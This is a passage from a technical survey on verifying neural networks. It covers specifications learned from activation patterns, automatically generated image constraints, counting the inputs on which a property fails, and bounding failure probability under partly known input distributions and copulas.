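That addresses the concern about merged images, but it doesn't show that the latent set contains the intended images. A line between two encodings has no width, so the encoding of a photograph of a half-turned head will almost never lie exactly on it. The printed formula lets each latent variable move independently, which would describe a box with the two encodings at opposite corners. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far the encodings of intermediate poses lie from the line. The distances were mostly small compared with those for an untrained model,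 but not zero. They accept that their method doesn't guarantee a complete description, and recommend it for changes that are difficult to define mathematically.

### Patterns of active neurons

Activation patterns, used earlier to infer input ranges, can also describe the situation directly. In the toy network, every input that leaves h₁ and h₂ both inactive gives g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, so y = 1. Stating this property requires no range on x₁ or x₂.

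In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) use training images to build a pattern of active and inactive neurons for each class. For the digit 1, they run all the training images of a 1 through the network. They record a neuron as active if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and as inactive if it is active for at most a share 1 − δ. The pattern omits all other neurons. P requires every neuron in the pattern to be in its recorded state, and Q requires some other digit to score higher than the digit 1.

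The main network in the study has four layers of 256 neurons. The pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 fixes 745 of these 1,024 neurons, so the verifier has at most 279 left to split.

A lower δ brings more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images follow it. Geng and colleagues counted the test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that follow the pattern for 1:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
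|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 1, the property fails. Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9, even among small changes to one image of a 1. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, whatever its pixel values. The proof covers 84% of the test images of a 1.

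That figure is the highest of the ten digits. At the same δ, the patterns for the other digits match between 71% and 82% of their test images. Small neighbourhoods around the training images cover none of the test images. In one example, a test image of a 1 differs from its closest training image by 0.53 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changes of only 0.2 can make the network classify that training image as an 8. Any box around the training image that is large enough to include the test image therefore also includes a misclassified image.

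Patterns worked less well for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, where Geng and colleagues combined them with a limit on how far each pixel may change. With a limit of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, they verified three of seven images, and only against confusion with one other class.

The proof shows that the network will answer "1" whenever it reacts internally as it usually does to a 1. This doesn't guarantee that the network recognises every 1, and a badly written 7 that causes the same internal reaction will be misread as a 1.

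*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* tries to cover the images that the patterns miss by removing neurons from a pattern one at a time, keeping each removal if Marabou can still prove the property. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, this shortened the patterns from more than 700 neurons to about 500 and raised their coverage of test images to between 97% and 99%. The method took over 700 verification runs per digit. A randomised version needed about 30 and covered about 93%. For the digit 1, the paper reports that the original pattern covers only 70%, although Geng and colleagues report 84% for the same type of network and the same δ. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so part of the apparent improvement may come from a lower starting point.

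The same paper shows that patterns can also help where ranges are available. For head-on encounters in one ACAS Xu network, boxes around three reference points covered 4% of the region where the advice is a weak left turn, and a shortened pattern covered 32%.

Large networks still have too many neurons to verify. VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014, has 8,192 in the layers that the study examined. The patterns estimated for it rejected all the manipulated images in a test, so they may be useful as a warning system even without a proof.

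### A detector that writes the pixel constraints

Some requirements concern a part of one particular image, such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". Once someone has marked the beak, this is an ordinary property, with the pixels outside the marked area fixed and those inside free to change. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, automate the marking:

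1. A language model reads the sentence and extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. A detector finds the object in the image and draws a rectangle around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle.
4. A program writes the constraints for that rectangle and passes them to an unmodified verifier.

The paper describes three settings: images, tables of data, and sound. According to the introduction, only the image version was implemented, but the evaluation also tests translating sentences about a table of credit applicants. The sound version, for requirements such as "detect the siren even if the drilling is louder", exists only as a design.

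On requirements about bird photographs, the language models identified the right object in 85 to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95 to 98%. The detector was much less accurate, and its best configuration found the right area in 55% of cases. In 83% of cases at least one configuration found it, but someone would have to recognise which one. For the credit data, where finding an "object" only means looking up a column, the success rate was 100%.

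Elboher and colleagues give an example in which the verifier finds a counterexample, but they don't report how many queries it proved or refuted. Their numbers therefore measure only how often the pipeline produces the right query.

If the rectangle around a bird's beak is too small, part of the beak stays fixed, and if it is too large, the verifier can also change the bird's head. The wording can also introduce errors. In one credit example, "younger than 50" becomes "at most 50", which includes applicants aged exactly 50.

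Elboher and colleagues' claim that the approach sacrifices neither soundness nor completeness is true of the query that reaches the verifier, but not of the sentence the user typed. The approval step connects the two. It works better here than it would for the other methods because a person can easily see whether a rectangle contains a beak. However, each proof applies to only one photograph.

### When the description doesn't match the situation

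Hand-written ranges can also miss realistic inputs, as with the ACAS Xu property that begins at 1,500 feet. But anyone can see from that range what it leaves out, whereas nobody can tell what a classifier or generator leaves out by reading its weights.

The problem comes from the training, not from using a network as a description. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) attach extra networks that they construct by hand. For example, to compare two inputs where the second must be larger, they let the verifier choose any two numbers, a and b, and add a layer that sorts them. A ReLU network can do this exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so it describes exactly the intended set. But this requires a formula for the set, which "the road bends to the right" doesn't have.

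The best available evidence for a trained description comes from counting how many of the labelled images of the situation it includes. Geng and colleagues report this count, and Cheng and colleagues could have computed it by counting the labelled bends that the classifier recognises and whose neuron values lie within the recorded limits. For both methods, running the network once on an image shows whether the description includes it, so a car could also record how often the proof applies while it drives. With a generator, checking each image requires a search for the closest image that the generator can produce.

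Such a count applies only to images like those in the sample. A description that includes 98% of the bends on one stretch of the A9 may include a much smaller share of those on a mountain road in snow.

The descriptions by Cheng and colleagues, Hanspal and Lomuscio, and Geng and colleagues all use the inner layers of the network under test. Retraining that network changes the roles of its neurons, so engineers have to learn the description and measure its coverage again. A runway generator or a beak detector doesn't depend on the network under test, so engineers can use the same one before and after retraining and compare the results on the same images.

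## How likely are the inputs on which a property fails?

A verifier returns SAT and a single counterexample whether a network fails on half of the described set or only on inputs that almost never occur. To tell these cases apart, we can measure the share of the set on which the network fails, or put a probability distribution on the inputs and bound the probability of failure.

### Counting the failures

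*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of inputs that satisfy both P and Q, divided by the number that satisfy P. The paper rounds inputs to a grid so that they can be counted. Its example network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and fails when its output is negative. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and the network fails on 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%.

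We can count the failing inputs with an ordinary verifier by checking whether any input in each box fails and whether any passes. If none fails, the box adds nothing to the count. If none passes, the whole box counts as failing. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in two and repeats both checks on each half.

In the toy network with x₁ = 1 and x₂ from −2 to 0, an output of zero or less is a failure. The first cut, at x₂ = −1, divides the range into two halves, and the left half passes. The second cut divides the right half at −0.5, and everything to the right of that cut fails. The third cut divides the remaining piece at −0.75 into a left part that passes and a right part that fails. The network therefore fails for x₂ from −0.75 to 0, which is a length of 0.75 out of 2, so the violation rate is 37.5%.

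Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting, like computing an exact preimage, is #P-hard. Their exact method took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, and didn't finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

They therefore also propose an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the box so that both sides hold about the same number of known failures, and keeps one side at random. Once the remaining region is small enough, it counts the failures there exactly and scales the result up. A single estimate can be too high, so the method repeats the procedure 350 times, lowers each estimate slightly and keeps the lowest. This lower bound is wrong only if all 350 estimates are still too high after being lowered, which has a probability below 1%. Applying the same method to the inputs that pass gives an upper bound on the number of failures.

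### Property 2 of ACAS Xu

Property 2 concerns a distant, slow intruder and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. Marzari and colleagues report that it fails on 34 of the 45 networks. For network 2_7, CountingProVe calculated, with at least 99% confidence, that the property fails on between 2.35% and 5.22% of the input box. This took four hours, whereas α,β-CROWN found a single counterexample in about eight seconds.

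The count of 34 is doubtful. It includes network 3_3, for which α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT in the same paper, and omits networks 1_6 and 5_3. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, quotes failure probabilities above zero for those two networks from an earlier tool, ProbStar. If all of these results are right, the property fails on at least 35 networks.

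A verifier would return SAT for both network 3_1 and network 5_3, but the ProbStar estimates put the failure probability at about 4.5% on 3_1 and about two in a billion on 5_3. These estimates assume that the inputs follow independent, bell-shaped distributions centred on the middle of the box.

Marzari and colleagues convert the lower bound for network 2_7 into 23,547 failing points at a resolution of three decimal places. That count is 2.35% of the points in a grid with two inputs from 0 to 1. But the box for property 2 has five inputs and about 200 billion points at this resolution, so the same lower bound of 2.35% corresponds to almost five billion failing points.

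Plain random sampling would have given a tighter estimate. A million inputs drawn uniformly from the box give the rate to within 0.2 percentage points at 99% confidence, and a network of this size can process them in seconds. Sampling is much less useful when failures are extremely rare, as on network 5_3.

### A share of a box is not a probability in operation

Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability of a failure. This is correct if every point in the box is equally likely, but the person who wrote P chose the box for other reasons. Changing the lower bound on x₂ in the toy example from −2 to −4 reduces the violation rate from 37.5% to 18.75%, although the network still fails on the same inputs.

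Even the choice of units affects the estimated failure rate. Suppose a network fails whenever an 8-megabit chunk takes more than two seconds to arrive. If we spread the download time evenly between 1 and 4 seconds, the network fails in two thirds of cases. If we instead spread the throughput evenly between 2 and 8 megabits per second, which covers the same downloads, it fails in one third. Neither figure measures how often a real connection is that slow.

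The ACAS Xu rate has the same limitation. It is based on an even spread over the box, where every direction, heading and speed is equally common, which is unlikely in real traffic. The rate also applies only to encounters inside the box, so we would have to multiply it by the probability that an encounter falls in property 2's box to get the probability of a failure in any encounter. Successive inputs on one flight resemble each other, so at a rate of 2.35%, most flights might have no bad answers while a few have many in a row, rather than one bad answer in every 43 calls.

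The rate can still help compare two networks on the same box, which is one of the uses that Marzari and colleagues propose. But the network with the smaller failing region is not necessarily safer, since most real inputs may fall in that region.

### Bounding the probability of failure

If we know how often different inputs occur, we can weight the parts of the box accordingly. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do this with the same technique that ordinary verifiers use. For a single failure probability, the idea is as follows:

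1. Bound the network's output over a box of inputs.
2. If the bounds prove that every input in the box fails, add the box's probability to the lower bound on failure.
3. If they prove that every input passes, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1.
4. If they are inconclusive, split the box and repeat.

The true probability always lies between the two bounds, so the search can stop as soon as they are close enough. Suppose x₂ in the toy network lies below −1 in 90% of cases, between −1 and −0.75 in 4%, between −0.75 and −0.5 in 4%, and above −0.5 in 2%. A cut at −1 shows that the failure probability is at most 10%. A cut at −0.5 then shows that it is at least 2%, and a cut at −0.75 shows that it is exactly 6%. The violation rate of 37.5% would have been a large overestimate.

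Computing the probability of failure is at least as hard as counting the failing inputs, because counting is the special case in which all inputs are equally likely. Even so, Boetius and colleagues report that their algorithm took a mean of 21 seconds on an ACAS Xu robustness study that took an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, 33 minutes. The algorithm's bounds are certain, given the distribution, while those of CountingProVe hold only with high confidence. It can also compare probabilities, for example to check that a hiring network accepts people from a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as people from an advantaged one.

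The method needs the probability of each box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range. If they aren't, the individual distributions are not enough to calculate it.

### Where correlation enters

Suppose two inputs are each high with probability 0.1, and the network fails only when both are high. If the inputs are independent, the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability is 0.1 if they are always high together and 0 if they never are. If we don't know how the inputs depend on each other, the failure probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

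The gap between the true probability and the one calculated by assuming independence grows with the number of inputs. Pensieve, a video-streaming system, takes eight download times as inputs. If each has a 0.1 probability of exceeding four seconds and they are independent, the probability that all eight do is one in 100 million. But a slow connection delays every chunk of video, so the true probability could be close to 0.1.

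Assuming that input variables are independent can also make failures look too likely. For example, when all chunks are the same size, a long download time can't occur together with a high throughput. If each is observed 10% of the time, assuming independence gives the combination a probability of 0.01 instead of 0. Any failures on such inputs are spurious counterexamples, but they still add to the estimated probability of failure.

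The dependence between inputs matters more for some requirements than for others. If one high input is enough for a failure, the probability of failure is 0.19 when the inputs are independent, and it stays between 0.1 and 0.2 however they depend on each other.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that describes how inputs depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed. Let F₁(x₁) be the probability that the first input is at most x₁, and F₂(x₂) the same for the second. According to Sklar's theorem, there is a copula C such that the probability of both at once is

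F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

In the example, each input is not high with probability 0.9, so neither is high with probability C(0.9, 0.9). The probability that both are high is then 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9), or C(0.9, 0.9) − 0.8:

| Dependence | C(u, v) | C(0.9, 0.9) | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| the inputs rise and fall together | the smaller of u and v | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| independent | u × v | 0.81 | 0.01 |
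| one rises as the other falls | u + v − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.80 | 0.00 |

We often know something about the dependence but not the exact copula. An imprecise copula sets a lower and an upper limit for C. If we know from data that C(0.9, 0.9) lies between 0.82 and 0.85, the failure probability lies between 0.02 and 0.05. This range is narrower than 0 to 0.1, and it excludes the value under independence, 0.01.

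### Carrying partly known dependence through a network

The example needed only one value of C because the failure condition was so simple. For a neural network, we have to follow the probabilities through its layers. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, set out a way to do this when both the individual distributions and the copula are known only within limits:

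1. Divide the range of each input into intervals, and give each interval a lowest and a highest possible probability.
2. Form cells by combining one interval from each input. The copula's value at the corners of a cell determines the cell's probability, with some corners added and others subtracted. For the lowest possible probability, use the lower limit of the copula at the corners to be added and the upper limit at those to be subtracted. For the highest, do the reverse.
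3. Use interval arithmetic to compute the range of each weighted sum over each cell. The cell's probability limits carry over to that range.
4. Keep a record of which cell produced which range. Two units in the new layer depend on each other because they share inputs, and this record gives the limits on their copula.
5. At a ReLU, merge all the intervals that contain zero or negative values into one. This loses precision, but the limits remain valid.
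6. At the output, add up the probabilities of the ranges that certainly satisfy the requirement, and of those that possibly do.

The final limits hold for every distribution and every dependence that fits the original description.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues report no experiments or network sizes, and leave the implementation to future work. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. With ten intervals for each of the 50 units in one hidden layer of ACAS Xu, the grid would have 10⁵⁰ cells. The researchers expect to need better ways of merging intervals to keep the computation manageable.

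The seminar slides by Goubault and colleagues report experiments with a simpler version of the method, in which the copula is known exactly. One network has two independent inputs, a single layer of two ReLUs, and two outputs. When the inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, we can work out by hand that the second output has a 0.25 probability of being at least 2. The ReLUs are dependent even though the inputs are independent. With 1,000 intervals per input, the method that ignores this dependence bounded the probability between 0.062 and 0.502. Tracking the copula narrowed the bounds to 0.248 and 0.252, and took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.6.

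Tracking it doesn't always help. With bell-shaped distributions and only ten intervals per input, doing so widened the range from 0–0.27 to 0–0.98, perhaps because merging at the ReLUs loses so much when the intervals are coarse.

The other experiments with copulas use networks that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. These networks have one to eight layers and three inputs: the positions of two trains and the speed of the moving one. In one scenario, a linear constraint requires the first train to be ahead of the second. The networks use sigmoid activations, which never map two different values to the same one, so they don't need the merging step.

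For ACAS Xu, Goubault and colleagues assumed independent inputs and replaced the intervals with zonotopes, symmetric shapes with flat faces that preserve linear relations between units. With 600,000 cells, they bounded the failure probability for property 2 on network 2_2 between 0.4% and 8.1% in 48 seconds. These bounds are guaranteed, but the upper one is 19 times the lower one. In the follow-up *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) acknowledge that this approach is too conservative and turn to sampling.

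### Can we trust the distribution?

A failure probability is more informative than a SAT answer alone, especially when a few failures are unavoidable and they only need to be rare enough. But its accuracy depends on the input distribution used to compute it. An UNSAT answer on the same box doesn't need a distribution, because it holds however often each input occurs.

The choice of input distribution can change the failure rate substantially. For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 2_9, CountingProVe finds a failure rate of at least 0.18% when every point in the input box is equally likely, while ProbStar estimates about 0.10% with the bell-shaped distributions. None of these distributions comes from recorded flights.

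Records help, but they contain little information about rare combinations of inputs, which often matter most. If 10,000 independent records contain no case of two inputs both being high, the probability of that combination could still be up to 0.03% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the network fails once in a million calls would require far more data, or an assumption about how the distribution continues beyond the data.

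The distribution may also change after deployment. Pensieve's training recordings left out fast connections, on which it failed to choose the highest quality. Under a distribution fitted to those recordings, this failure would have looked rare, however common fast connections are in use. A controller can also change its own inputs. If engineers retrain a congestion controller to send faster, queues and losses change too, so a distribution recorded with the old controller no longer fits the new one.

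A small shift in the input distribution can greatly increase a small failure probability. Suppose a network fails with probability 0.1% under the assumed distribution, and after deployment 2% of the probability moves to other inputs. If the network fails on all of those inputs, its failure probability rises to as much as 2.1%. The same shift would raise a failure probability of 50% to at most 52%.

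Stating the distribution and the copula as ranges offers some protection, because the result then covers every shift that stays within the ranges. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues argue for ranges on the grounds that a single precise distribution can create false confidence. But someone has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may exclude the true distribution, and if they are wide enough to cover any plausible change, the bounds on the probability of failure may be too loose to be useful.
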